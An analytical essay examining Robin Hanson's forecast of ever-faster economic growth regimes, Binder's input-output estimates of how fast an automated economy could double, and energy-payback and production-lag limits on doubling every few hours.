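Hanson writes in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that after the em era "something else may happen, I know not what". He told the economist Bryan Caplan in a 2016 exchange on Econlib that he could say little about what would happen after that year or two, even if humans survived it. In Overcoming Bias' *A Post-Em-Era Hint* he guesses at what could enable a later era. Roughly midway through, each past era produced a pair of innovations in calculating and communicating, such as reasoning and language among foragers, or mathematics and writing among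 farmers. Ems might similarly find a better language for expressing brain states, or new kinds of prediction markets for sharing what they believe. Hanson calls these "crude speculations" from three data points.

Hanson came closest to forecasting two successive transitions in *AI Risk Again*, an Overcoming Bias post written after the release of ChatGPT. He expects that sometime in the next few centuries the economy will go through a transition of about a decade, after which it may double every few months or faster. He adds that another switch to a still faster mode might plausibly occur "within a year or two from then," but he gives no doubling time for that mode.

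### Two or three data points

Hanson's three CES estimates agree closely, but the next doubling time is less certain than that agreement suggests. If the number of times the doubling time halves in each jump follows a bell curve, the standard 95% prediction range from three observations is a 48-fold to 650-fold speedup. The next doubling time would then be between half a week and seven weeks. After two jumps, the range would be 13 minutes to 14 hours.

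These ranges depend on including brain growth, which Hanson admitted "is not obviously a growth in world product". Without it, only the two jumps between economic regimes remain, too few to show how much the speed-up varies. The 95% range for a single step then runs from a slight slowdown to a speed-up of nearly 40,000-fold, so the next doubling time could be anything from seven years to an hour and a half.

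The rule also does badly when applied to the past. Someone in the farming era who knew the two earlier jumps would have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by 158 or 239 and predicted that output would next double every 5.8 or 3.8 years. Output has never doubled in less than about fifteen years, so the prediction was between 2.6 and 4 times too fast. It looks successful only when compared with the CES estimate of 6.3 years.

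Hanson also chose the regimes after seeing the data, and his list has changed. The 2004 essay adds the expansion of the universe, in which the distance between galaxies doubles about every ten billion years. It compares this with the mass of the largest brain, then with the number of human hunters and finally with world product. Steady jumps are easier to find when one can choose both the events and the quantity to measure. Hanson replies in the essay that he left out writing, cities, steam engines and hundreds of other inventions because none of them changed the growth rate by itself. That is a real criterion, but applying it requires knowing when the growth rate changed, and the estimates for early history are not good enough to show that.

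*The Great Cycle Rule*, a post on Overcoming Bias, shows the danger of finding patterns after the fact more clearly. Hanson observes that each era has a main cycle lasting roughly a quarter to a third of its doubling time: ice ages of 100,000 years for foragers, rises and falls of empires over two or three centuries for farmers, and business cycles of about five years for industry. An economy that doubled every month would then have a main cycle of about a week. The post also repeats an earlier pattern in typical group size, which went from thirty to a thousand to a million, each roughly the square of the last. The next era would have groups of a trillion. Squaring once more, which Hanson does not do, gives groups of 10^24, more than a hundred trillion times the present human population.

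A reader replied on Overcoming Bias that the cycle rule needs a common cause, and that nothing about the growth of forager populations is likely to have set the timing of ice ages. Another reader said the method was cherry-picking coincidences. Hanson answered that he was reporting all the big correlations he could see. That answers a charge that he hid the failures, but anyone who searches enough history will find some correlations by chance, even if he reports them all.

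In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicted that the economy would start doubling every month or faster within "a century or so". One reader objected on Overcoming Bias that most people who heard the prediction would be dead before anyone could check it, and another asked Hanson to announce his tests before seeing the data.

### The slowdown since 1960

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that recent growth suggests the long era of rising growth rates is over. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year on average in the 1960s but by about 3% in the 2010s, even though it doubled roughly three times between 1960 and the early 2020s. According to Vinding, three doublings had brought a clear rise in the growth rate at every earlier point in history. For example, the economy doubled about three times between 600 BC and 1715, and the Industrial Revolution followed.

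Vinding calls this weak evidence and uses it mainly against the claim that history favours a new, faster regime. He relies on De Long's series, as Hanson does, and its early part is too rough to show whether growth ever fell for three doublings in a row. Slower population growth, which has taken about one percentage point off annual growth since 1968, also explains some of the fall, but not all of it. Growth in output per head in the most advanced economies shows no sign of speeding up either, and Davidson thinks recent data suggest it is slowing.

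A slowdown within the industrial era also doesn't conflict with the idea of regimes. In the 2008 article that Econlib quotes, Hanson says growth within an era depends on two opposing forces: innovators use up the easy ideas, while a larger economy can explore more ideas. A new sector could also start growing quickly while the old economy slows, but it would hardly affect total output until it was large.

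The slowdown undermines Hanson's 6.3-year starting point and also pushes back the date of any switch that depends on a certain number of doublings. In the 2004 essay, Hanson expected a new regime within about seven more doublings, which he took to be seventy years. At the present pace, seven doublings would take about 150 years.

### What could set the size of a jump

Hanson's rule doesn't explain why each jump in speed should be about as large as the last. Hanson suggested that a faster regime has to wait for a threshold of size or technology. That could explain why a regime ends after a certain amount of growth, but not why the next should grow 150 times faster instead of three times or ten thousand times. *A note on historical economic growth* treats Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess, but notes that there are no very strong reasons to expect new regimes to follow any particular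 pattern.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions what justifies applying the trend at all. It gives the example of a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. Nobody would estimate the effects from the usual length of economic transitions, but people know to ignore that trend only because they understand what bombs do. Choosing the right trend therefore requires some understanding of causes. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic called the rates arbitrary but "offer[ed] no other basis for estimating such rates". This is a fair objection to anyone who offers a rival forecast with no better support, but it doesn't make his own numbers reliable, since the evidence may support only a very wide range.

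Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. Hanson had anticipated this objection in the 2004 essay, writing that predictions of farming or industry would have seemed just as crazy. That is a good reason not to reject a forecast merely because it sounds absurd, but many false forecasts would have sounded crazy too.

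He also agreed that no one should take such growth seriously without at least a sketch of how it could happen, and he offered one. About 70% of world income pays for human labour, and the number of workers can grow only as fast as the population. If machines could do almost everything people do, the supply of workers could grow as fast as the economy could build them. In simple growth models, output could then double in a month, a week or less. When Finney reposted the essay, he pointed out that Hanson had earlier doubted that any single invention would quickly switch the world to very fast growth, because even a broadly useful technology like the computer takes so long to absorb.

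If labour stopped limiting growth, the economy could grow faster, but the labour argument does not establish how much faster. Hanson bases the new speed partly on a physical estimate of how quickly factories could duplicate themselves. *The Age of Em* derives a doubling time of a few weeks from the historical trend and the time factories take to duplicate their own mass, while *AI Risk Again* puts the doubling time of a fully automated factory at a few months. These factory estimates give some support for a doubling time of weeks or months, independent of the count of past regimes. Hanson offers no such estimate for a doubling time of hours.

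## How fast industry could copy itself with known methods

Factories already make nearly everything that other factories consist of, such as machine tools, steel frames, motors, and power lines. But they cannot make workers, and with a fixed workforce, each further doubling of machines adds so little output that investment soon becomes unprofitable.

Binder, a researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless, Binder argues, because nobody would be free to staff them.

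If factories could also make workers, as Hanson's sketch of a machine workforce supposes, the time a stock of machines takes to copy itself would limit growth.

### The Von Neumann growth rate

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it.

Suppose there is only one kind of machine, and it can do two jobs. In a steel mill, a machine makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. In a machine shop, it makes two new machines a year, and each new machine contains 5 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

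With 100 machines, the best split is 50 in the mills and 50 in the shops. The mills then make steel at a rate of 500 tonnes a year, exactly enough for the shops to build 100 machines a year. Any other split would either leave the shops short of steel or produce more than they could use. Ten machines a year wear out, so the stock grows at a continuous rate of 90% a year and doubles in about nine months.

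The same technology can also give slow growth. If 80 of the 100 machines make consumer goods and only 20 make steel and machines, the economy builds 20 machines a year and loses 10. Its stock grows at 10% a year and doubles in seven years. The Von Neumann rate is a property of the production methods, and an actual economy can grow far more slowly.

The calculation reduces to one number, the total machine time that goes into a new machine. Here that is half a year in the shop plus half a year in the mill. If H is this total in years and d is the share of machines that wear out each year, the growth rate is

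g = 1/H − d

Speeding up the machine shops alone would have a limited effect, because the steel would still take as long to make. If the shops worked ten times faster, H would fall only from 1 year to 0.55 years, and the doubling time from nine months to about five. Even infinitely fast shops would leave a doubling time of more than four months. For this economy to double every six hours, making a new machine and its steel would have to take less than nine hours of machine time in total.

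### Applying it to American industry

Binder made the same calculation for the United States in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts. The calculation starts from input-output tables, in which the government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

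Binder used the tables for 2017, divided into 398 sectors, and looked for the fastest growth rate g that satisfies

x = (A + D + gB) x

Here x is a list of every sector's yearly output. A gives the goods that each sector uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. B gives the buildings and equipment each sector must own per dollar of yearly output, and D gives the part of that capital it must replace each year. The equation requires total output to cover current inputs, replacements and new capital, with nothing left for consumers or export. Only one growth rate satisfies it with positive output in every sector, and that rate requires one mix of industries.

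The capital figures come from official statistics on about 60 types of asset. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value each year and buildings 2–4%. Binder added roads, water systems and public power companies, which private industry needs but does not own. This raised the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

If labour cost nothing and plants ran as they do now, this economy would grow 61% a year, compounded continuously, and double in 1.1 years. To put a price on labour, Binder added one sector that makes robots and another that runs data centres. A $30,000 robot body does the physical work of about four people because it runs day and night. A server with eight AI chips does the mental work of about 130 people and costs about $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply. Binder based the computing requirement on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate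 for the human brain, but the plausible range of that estimate spans a factor of ten thousand.

The table gives doubling times in months, and each row adds a cost to those above it. "Full production" means that no machine is idle during existing shifts. "Emergency" means working around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, and the last column allows no stops.

| What the calculation includes | Current use | Full production | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
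|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 16 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays of 1 month for equipment, 6 for buildings | 18 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Part of output consumed | 36 | 28 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots could do maintenance faster than people but tools would still wear out and equipment would still need to cool. Such an economy would double in 9 to 14 months if everything were reinvested, or in 15 to 26 months after allowing for consumption.

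These figures describe physical output. Binder does not convert them into world product, because prices would change too much as machines became cheap.

Robot manufacturing and data centres, which supply the replacement for human labour, together make up only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing mix. Construction rises from 4.7% to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. In the detailed results, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time at emergency use from about 11 months to 18, although Binder claims in the essay that such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

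Apart from fuel, the depletion of mineral deposits would slow growth only slightly at first. As miners turn to poorer ores, they need more equipment for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates two to three times as much for copper, nickel, lead and zinc over the first several doublings, which would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year. The estimate becomes unreliable when the economy is ten times its present size, because copper ore would then be close to the grade below which the metal no longer forms separate mineral grains. Extracting copper from ore below that grade could take hundreds of times as much energy.

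Oil is the more immediate problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. An economy run entirely on electricity would double in about 18 months with solar panels and batteries, or 17 with nuclear power, not counting construction delays. The table's mining and fuel row is supposed to cover the move away from fossil fuels, but its 12 months at emergency use is well below both estimates. The solar estimate also includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder has since agreed is too little. Binder's later estimate, closer to two years than one, is more believable for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels.

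The free-labour calculation gives similar doubling times for other countries. Binder repeated it for 18 countries using coarser tables with 45 sectors. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data were unreliable, the doubling times ranged from about 1 year in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany, with the United States at 1.3 years.

### Moving today's economy to the fastest-growing mix

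The Von Neumann rate applies only once an economy has the right mix of industries, and today's economy makes far too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of the series, Binder used a simpler table of 71 sectors to work out the fastest way to shift from today's mix to the right one while keeping consumption at its present level.

The best way to grow an economy hardly depends on what it is eventually meant to produce. For almost any distant goal, the quickest plan is to build up the fastest-growing mix of goods first and turn to the final product near the end, much as a driver on a long trip goes out of the way to reach a motorway. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem.

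Machinery and metal production could double within months because they start so small. Energy is the slowest of the essential industries to grow because it is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder used energy output to measure the size of the whole economy, since everything else depends on energy. Energy output first doubles after 2.4 years if plants run around the clock and there are no construction delays, or after 4.3 years if plants run as they do now.

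Delays and consumption lengthen the transition. If plants run around the clock, new capital takes half a year to arrive, and half of output is saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Converting existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but much of that is housing, and people are using most of the rest.

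The transition could also begin with a small investment. In a simpler model, investors build a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put 13% of national income into it, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%. The smaller investment is enough because most of the growth comes from the new sector's own reinvestment.

### Production without people, and older methods

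The first two parts assume that robots do people's current jobs in the same buildings and with the same equipment. Industry chose those methods when wages were high and interest rates low. In the third part, Binder asks what would change if producers adapted known methods to cheap labour and scarce capital.

The most certain gain comes from leaving out whatever exists only for human workers. An automated company needs no offices or payroll department, and its excavators need no driver's cab. If plants run around the clock and construction delays are short, removing these raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year.

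Three other changes are harder to estimate:

- AI could run average plants more like the best ones. The most productive tenth of American plants make at least about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, although Binder counts only a third of the measured spread as a gap that better management could close.
- Producers could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years spends nearly all its life as a negligible part of the capital stock. Durability is then worth little.
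- Industries could use more workers and fewer machines, since robots and computing would cost about 8% of a present wage.

All four changes together bring the rate to 1.28 a year. With more optimistic limits on how cheaply producers could build equipment, it reaches 1.41. Those limits deserve little trust, because Binder got them from Anthropic's AI model Claude and acknowledges that no measurements support them. But they add only about 10% to the combined rate.

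Binder then looked at older American tables and found that the free-labour Von Neumann rate has more than halved since 1947. The rate fell despite seventy years of technical progress because much of that progress consisted of replacing workers with machinery. A modern steel mill, for example, needs far fewer people and much more capital for each tonne of steel. That is an improvement when labour is expensive, but the extra capital slows growth if factories can make workers cheaply.

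To see how much older methods could help, Binder had a computer program search the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for the cheapest way to make each product. If the program chose an old method, it had to use all of that method's inputs. Only 97 of the 398 sectors had goods similar enough to compare across the years. The program mostly chose methods from the oldest tables for heavy materials and from the 1987 table for machinery.

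| Methods (plants running around the clock, short delays) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, robots in place of workers | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same without offices and other human needs | 0.88 | 9 months |
| All four changes to 2017 methods | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Best-measured older methods, without human needs | 1.12 | 7 months |
| All comparable older methods, better management and cheaper equipment, without human needs | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

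Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The faster end depends on several uncertain gains adding up. It also leaves out the effect of poorer ores and scarcer fuel, which Binder did not recalculate for the new methods. The slower end depends much less on those gains, since the best-measured older methods already give a doubling time of seven months once human needs are removed. Either way, consumption would lengthen the doubling time.

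### Two rougher estimates

Davidson and a colleague, Hadshar, had reached similar figures a year earlier with much simpler arithmetic in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought. They asked how long the number of robots would take to double if AI could do all the thinking but physical technology stayed the same. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots had taken six years.

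The first method compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce in a year. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. If new factories started producing immediately and never wore out, compounding would shorten the doubling time to 1.4 years.

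This comparison leaves out labour, which Forethought puts at very roughly half of production costs. Forethought argues that running factories day and night would more than make up for that, and that better management by AI could make growth two to four times faster. Together, these adjustments give a doubling time of about a year or less.

The second method is to estimate how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive as the average worker would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

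Forethought rightly does not treat five months as a doubling time, because a robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. The factory's owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. An economy that doubled its robots every few months would have to build new factories at the same pace, pay for them at once, and finish each one in weeks. After allowing for these costs and for savings from cheap AI labour, Forethought again estimates a doubling time of about a year or less, though it gives this method less weight.

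Binder's model shows even more clearly that a robot's payback time can be a poor guide to how fast the economy doubles. At the prices in his model, a robot pays for itself in six weeks, yet the whole economy takes about a year to double. Even if robots were free, the economy would double only slightly faster, because it would still have to build its steel mills, power plants and machine shops.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it appears. Forethought credits Binder and another researcher with suggesting its first method, which is in effect Binder's calculation with a single sector. All the methods assume full automation, and all assume that present prices measure how much physical effort production takes. If either assumption is badly wrong, all the estimates are wrong in the same direction. Binder's calculation improves on the factory comparison in one important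 way, because it counts the mines, power plants and roads that manufacturers depend on.

Forethought's estimate of the initial doubling time also varies, from on the order of a year in the main text to "a few years, rather than months or decades" at the end of the appendix.

### Chips, prices and remaining human tasks

One reader of Binder's first post suspected that advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck. Chip plants are among the most complex factories and take a long time to build, so doubling their output every year with present technology might be very hard. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for slow construction. He added that he had not investigated the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of his larger sectors.

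His answer works better for the steady state than for the years before it. Once there are enough chip plants, they only have to grow as fast as everything else. During the transition, they have to expand from their present size, and their small share of total spending doesn't make that easy. djbinder accepts that growth could slow severely if each AI worker needed a thousand times more computing than he assumes, although he expects the problem to be short-lived. At his hardware prices, each worker would then need more than $3 million of data centre.

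A more general problem is that the tables record dollars, while machines need particular parts and materials. Binder argues that the tables are detailed enough to track the physical quantities closely. Using dollars does not in itself distort the growth rate. Measuring steel in tonnes instead would give the same rate if the steel industry made one uniform product and charged every buyer the same price.

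Each real sector contains many different products, so its figures are averages. The capital data cover only about 70 industries, so many of the 398 sectors share the same estimate. Averaging does not obviously make growth look faster, since the American free-labour rate is 0.57 with 71 sectors and 0.61 with 398. But an average could hide a single machine that is very slow to make, which is the kind of bottleneck that would matter most. Leontief's steel forecast is good evidence that the tables can predict the needs of a growing economy, but weaker evidence that they can do so when machinery's share of output is sixteen times as large.

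The assumption that machines can do every necessary task matters more than either of these. Binder writes that current AI systems are not close to doing all the cognitive work people do. He expects a few missing tasks to make little difference at first, since people who lose other jobs could do them. If one task in twenty still needed people, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

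Twentyfold growth, a little over four doublings, would transform the economy. Growth would then slow toward the growth rate of the human workforce unless the remaining tasks were automated too, which Binder thinks would probably happen in time. The twentyfold figure assumes that nearly everyone can learn the remaining jobs and is willing to move to them, which is optimistic if those jobs need rare skills.

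He also argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. The forum user who reposted the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026) drew a narrower conclusion, that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but is very little evidence of how likely it is. That is fair, because the calculation estimates how fast an automated economy would grow but doesn't estimate the probability that anyone will build one.

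### From six months to six hours

A doubling time of six months would be more than forty times shorter than today's 22 years. It happens to match what Hanson's rule gives when applied to the present pace of growth. But it is more than ten times longer than the 1.3 to 2.3 weeks he gets from his 6.3-year figure, so known methods better support a next regime in which the economy doubles in months than one in which it doubles in weeks.

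A doubling time of six months is about 700 times longer than one of six hours. All of Binder's changes together, including methods from five different decades, shorten the doubling time by a factor of less than three. Reaching six hours would take another six or seven reductions by the same factor. Binder concludes that without better technology, existing or historical methods cannot push growth much beyond a continuous rate of 2 a year, or about three doublings a year.

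Better technology would also have to speed up every essential stage of production, for the same reason that faster machine shops could not make up for slow steel mills. Power supply is one such stage. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that an economy running on solar panels can grow no faster than the panels generate the energy used to make them, even if everything else is free.

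## Energy payback and production delays

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) of energy to make and delivers 10 MJ a day. Its energy payback time, the time it takes to produce the energy spent on making it, is ten days. If all the power from such panels went into making more, every ten panels would yield one more each day. The stock would grow at a continuous rate of 10% a day and double in about a week. It could not grow any faster, because the panels would already be using all the energy they collect to make more panels.

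If P is the payback time, the growth rate g and doubling time T of the power supply have these limits:

g ≤ 1/P and T ≥ 0.693 × P

For power to double every six hours, the energy payback time can be at most 8.7 hours, even if all the power goes into building more capacity. If half goes to other uses, the limit is 4.3 hours. According to RenewEconomy's *Solar keeps on getting better*, the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany finds that typical solar systems can repay their energy in a year or less. Binder's input-output tables give 1.6 years for a grid of large solar plants, counting all indirect inputs. With a payback time of one year, power could double only every eight months. A six-hour doubling time requires a payback time about a thousand times shorter.

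Because all physical production uses energy, this limit applies to the whole economy. More efficient machines could let output grow faster than the power supply for a while, but ten doublings on constant power would require making each unit with about a thousandth of the energy originally needed.

A small sector can also grow faster than its own energy payback allows by drawing energy from the rest of the economy, but an entire economy cannot. Solar power did this for years. Two Stanford researchers found that the industry "likely" became a net provider of electricity only in 2012, according to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013). They expected it to finish repaying its energy debt between 2015 and 2020. Kessides and Wade (2010), in *Towards a Sustainable Global Energy Supply Infrastructure*, mention fears that a very rapid shift to renewables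 would similarly "cannibalize" energy from existing power plants.

Fast growth depends much more on the energy used before a plant starts up than on the energy the plant returns over its life. Kessides and Wade's *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners* (2011) shows this with data on Japanese power plants from 2002. Coal plants and wind turbines both returned six times the energy put into them over thirty years. But a coal plant took about eight weeks to produce as much energy as its construction had used, and a wind turbine took 3.4 years, because most of the energy that goes into coal power is used gradually over decades of operation. If operators reinvested a fifth of their output, coal power could double in 1.3 years and wind power in 28.5 years. The wind figures are long out of date, as Kessides and Wade acknowledge, but the reason for the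 difference still applies.

### Embodied energy and the Gibbs floor

Embodied energy is the energy used to make a kilogram of material or a finished device. Thermodynamics sets a minimum, called the Gibbs floor, on the energy needed to make a material from its natural feedstock. In aluminium ore, for example, the aluminium is strongly bonded to oxygen, and separating the two takes at least 29 MJ per kilogram of metal. Industry uses about 76 MJ/kg. For steel, the floor is 6.6 MJ/kg and industry uses about 13 MJ/kg.

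Binder compared embodied energy with the Gibbs floor for 123 materials. Most floors lie between a few and a few tens of MJ/kg. Eleven are below zero, including copper's, because sulphur in the ore releases more energy as it turns into sulphuric acid than the metal absorbs. Copper still takes about 37 MJ/kg to produce, largely because miners must process some 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

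Actual energy use is also closer to the minimum than these figures suggest. Standard tables of embodied energy count the fuel burned to generate electricity, which contains much more energy than the electricity delivered. The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Getting closer to the minimum usually requires more elaborate equipment, which also takes energy to build.

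Better processing could therefore shorten the payback time of Binder's solar designs by a factor of three or four, but not a thousand. Most of the possible saving comes from using less material. Today's solar panels are heavy mainly because they have to survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a lighter panel that lasts only one year would still generate more than enough energy to make another.

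### One square metre of solar film

Binder, with help from Claude, designed the lightest panel that might work for a year. It is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, and robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that half a micrometre is enough. A square metre of film weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.08 MJ to make. The plastic accounts for nearly half of that energy, and the perovskite for only 7%.

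A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Binder assumes that the film converts 25% of this to electricity and then loses a fifth to dust, heat and wiring:

200 W × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 W, or 3.46 MJ a day

Payback with present processes: 4.08 / 3.46 = 1.2 days

Payback at the Gibbs floor: 1.24 / 3.46 = 0.36 days, or 8.6 hours

If making the film took only the floor energy, its area could double in almost exactly six hours. Thinner plastic would shorten that time, because more than nine-tenths of this film's floor energy is in the plastic. A perfect cell with two absorbing layers would convert about 46% of sunlight, cutting the doubling time to a little over three hours. But laboratory cells of this type have reached only 28%, and manufacturers do not yet make them at scale.

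Binder's film covers a large area with little mass, weighing only 2.5 kilograms for each kilowatt of average power. This also answers part of an older objection to solar power. Kessides and Wade argue that renewables face deep physical limits on growth because they collect so little power per square metre and so need very large structures.

### Wires and batteries

To run a factory, a solar film needs copper cables to gather the current and a converter to raise the voltage. Together, these take almost half as much energy to make as the film. The system also needs a transmission line if the user is far away and storage if the factory runs at night.

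Binder chose iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust. Their main ingredient costs almost nothing, but a battery that delivers 1 MJ a night takes 3.8 MJ to build, with a floor of 1.1 MJ. This is because the strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy matter can hold and also largely determines how much energy it takes to make the material. The batteries return only about 55% of the energy put into them, so the system also needs more film. The design depends on a catalyst lasting a year, but researchers have tested it for only a few hundred hours.

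The table gives Binder's payback times in days for the complete system.

| Distance to users | No storage, present processes | No storage, Gibbs floor | Storage, present processes | Storage, Gibbs floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On site | 1.7 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 4.3 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 | 15.3 | 28.4 | 9.9 |

On long lines, storage shortens the payback time. A line without storage has to carry the midday peak and sits idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor as a line that carries the same energy at a steady rate.

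In these calculations, power can double in a few hours only if it is used on site without storage and every material is made at the Gibbs floor. The payback time is then 0.44 days, which gives a doubling time of about 7 hours. This also assumes that factories take no energy to build and that every input becomes working equipment at once. Even then, the system would grow only in daylight, doubling faster than every 7 hours around noon and stopping at night. Bringing in power from wherever the sun is up would require far more than 3,000 km of line.

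### How delays slow growth

A production lag is the time between committing an input and having a working product. It slows growth because each delivery comes from an earlier, smaller economy. Suppose a stock of capital K produces a times itself in new capital each day, and each batch starts work after a lag of L days. Then

dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

If the stock grows steadily as e^(gt), the two sides match only when

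a = g × e^(gL)

The factor e^(gL) is how much the economy grows during the lag. If the doubling time is T, this factor equals 2^(L/T). The lag therefore makes little difference if it is short compared with the doubling time, but a very large one if it spans several doublings.

An economy that doubles every six hours grows at a continuous rate of 2.77 a day. With no lag, each unit of capital has to produce 2.77 times itself a day. With a two-hour lag, it has to produce 2.77 × 1.26, or about 3.5 times itself. With a one-day lag, the economy doubles four times before a new batch of capital starts work, so each unit has to produce 2.77 × 16, or about 44 times itself a day, and fifteen times as much capital would be in production as in use. With a one-week lag, each unit would have to produce about 740 million times itself a day.

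Capital productive enough to double in six hours without a production lag would take about 16 hours to double with a one-day lag and 2.2 days with a one-week lag. Making the capital more productive would help less and less, because productivity has to rise exponentially to bring the doubling time much below the lag.

In *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, Bambi (2008) studied the same equation for ordinary growth and proved that an economy of this kind has exactly one steady growth path and approaches it in waves. An economy that sped up suddenly would therefore receive its new capital in surges, and the steady rates calculated here would apply only after the surges died down.

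For a power system, a is 1 divided by the payback time. With a two-hour lag, power could double every six hours only if the payback time were at most 6.9 hours, but bare film at the Gibbs floor has a payback time of 8.6 hours. With a one-day lag, the payback time would have to be at most about 32 minutes.

Binder gave each production step its own lag and weighted it by the energy committed at that point. The weighted average lag was 1.4 days for the on-site system at the Gibbs floor and around two days or more for the others. These figures already assume that robots work nonstop, factories are next to each other and materials never wait in a queue. Adding the lags raises the shortest doubling time from about 7 hours to about 22. At present embodied energies, the lags raise that system's doubling time from 1.2 days to 2.3. Lags matter less for the systems with 1,000 km of line because those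 were already slow, and their doubling times rise only from 7–9 days to 9–10.

### The slowest steps

Some delays come from poor organisation and others from heat and chemistry. The durations below are Binder's estimates for the solar system, except those for concrete and chips, which come from the industry data in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

| Step | Time | Reason for the wait |
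|---|---|---|
| Making an advanced chip | 90 days | Many operations, one after another |
| Curing precast concrete | 2 weeks | Cement hardens slowly as it reacts with water |
| Heating up a new furnace or smelter | 1 to 2 weeks | Fast heating cracks the lining |
| Purifying copper or nickel by electrolysis | 1 week | Higher currents make the metal grow in spikes |
| Installing a battery and charging it | 2 days | Installation, first charge and waiting for sunrise |
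| Laying out a solar field | 1 day | Layout and waiting for sunrise |
| Smelting aluminium | 1 day | Metal spends this long in the molten bath |
| Cooling cast steel | 18 hours | Air carries heat away slowly |
| Cracking feedstock for plastic | 12 hours | The reaction takes this long |

Electrolysis has little effect on the solar power system because the copper and nickel refined this way go into thin parts that account for only about 4% of the committed energy. Refiners could also harvest thinner plates sooner, but this would require more tanks and handling. Steel foundations can replace concrete in many places. Binder expects AI to shorten most manufacturing cycles to about a third of their length, but assumes concrete curing times won't change because the chemistry sets them.

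Cutting the production time for advanced chips from 90 days to a third of that would still leave a month, or 120 doublings at six hours each. No plausible rise in productivity could make up for that delay. Producers could instead stockpile chips, but four doublings, which take a single day, would need fifteen spare chips for every one in use. A stockpile could therefore support a brief burst of growth, but the economy would be assembling parts it had made earlier rather than reproducing itself.

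Waiting for sunrise is harder to avoid. About two-thirds of the energy committed to the system is held up in an installation step that takes one to two days, much of it spent waiting for daylight. An economy that doubles every six hours has to install equipment around the clock. A solar field that robots finish just before dawn can be working within minutes, but equipment finished at dusk sits idle for about two doublings. A power source that doesn't depend on daylight would remove this delay.

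Freight can go faster if it uses more energy. A truck averaging 80 km an hour covers 1,000 km in about twelve hours, or two doublings. A cargo plane takes an hour or two but uses about 6.5 MJ to carry a kilogram that far, compared with 0.22 MJ for electric rail. Flying a square metre of solar film 1,000 km would use four and a half hours of its output, while rail would use about nine minutes. Local production would avoid both the delay and the energy use, but only at sites with all the necessary raw materials nearby.

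Shortening any one of these steps does little, because the delays add up along the supply chain. After energy is spent smelting aluminium, the smelting has to finish, the metal has to be made into wire, and crews have to string the line. To double every six hours, an economy would need nearly all its energy-intensive steps, from ore to working equipment, to take no more than a couple of hours in total, but several steps in the table each take longer than that.

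### The energy cost of factories

So far the solar system has had the use of free factories, but smelters, chip plants and trucks take energy to build as well. In a slowly growing economy this adds little to the cost of each product, because a factory spreads its embodied energy over decades of output. A fast-growing economy has mostly new factories that have produced very little so far. At a growth rate g, their average age is 1/g, and the energy cost of each product is

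e + gE/r

where e is the energy used directly, E the energy embodied in the machine and r the number of units it makes per day.

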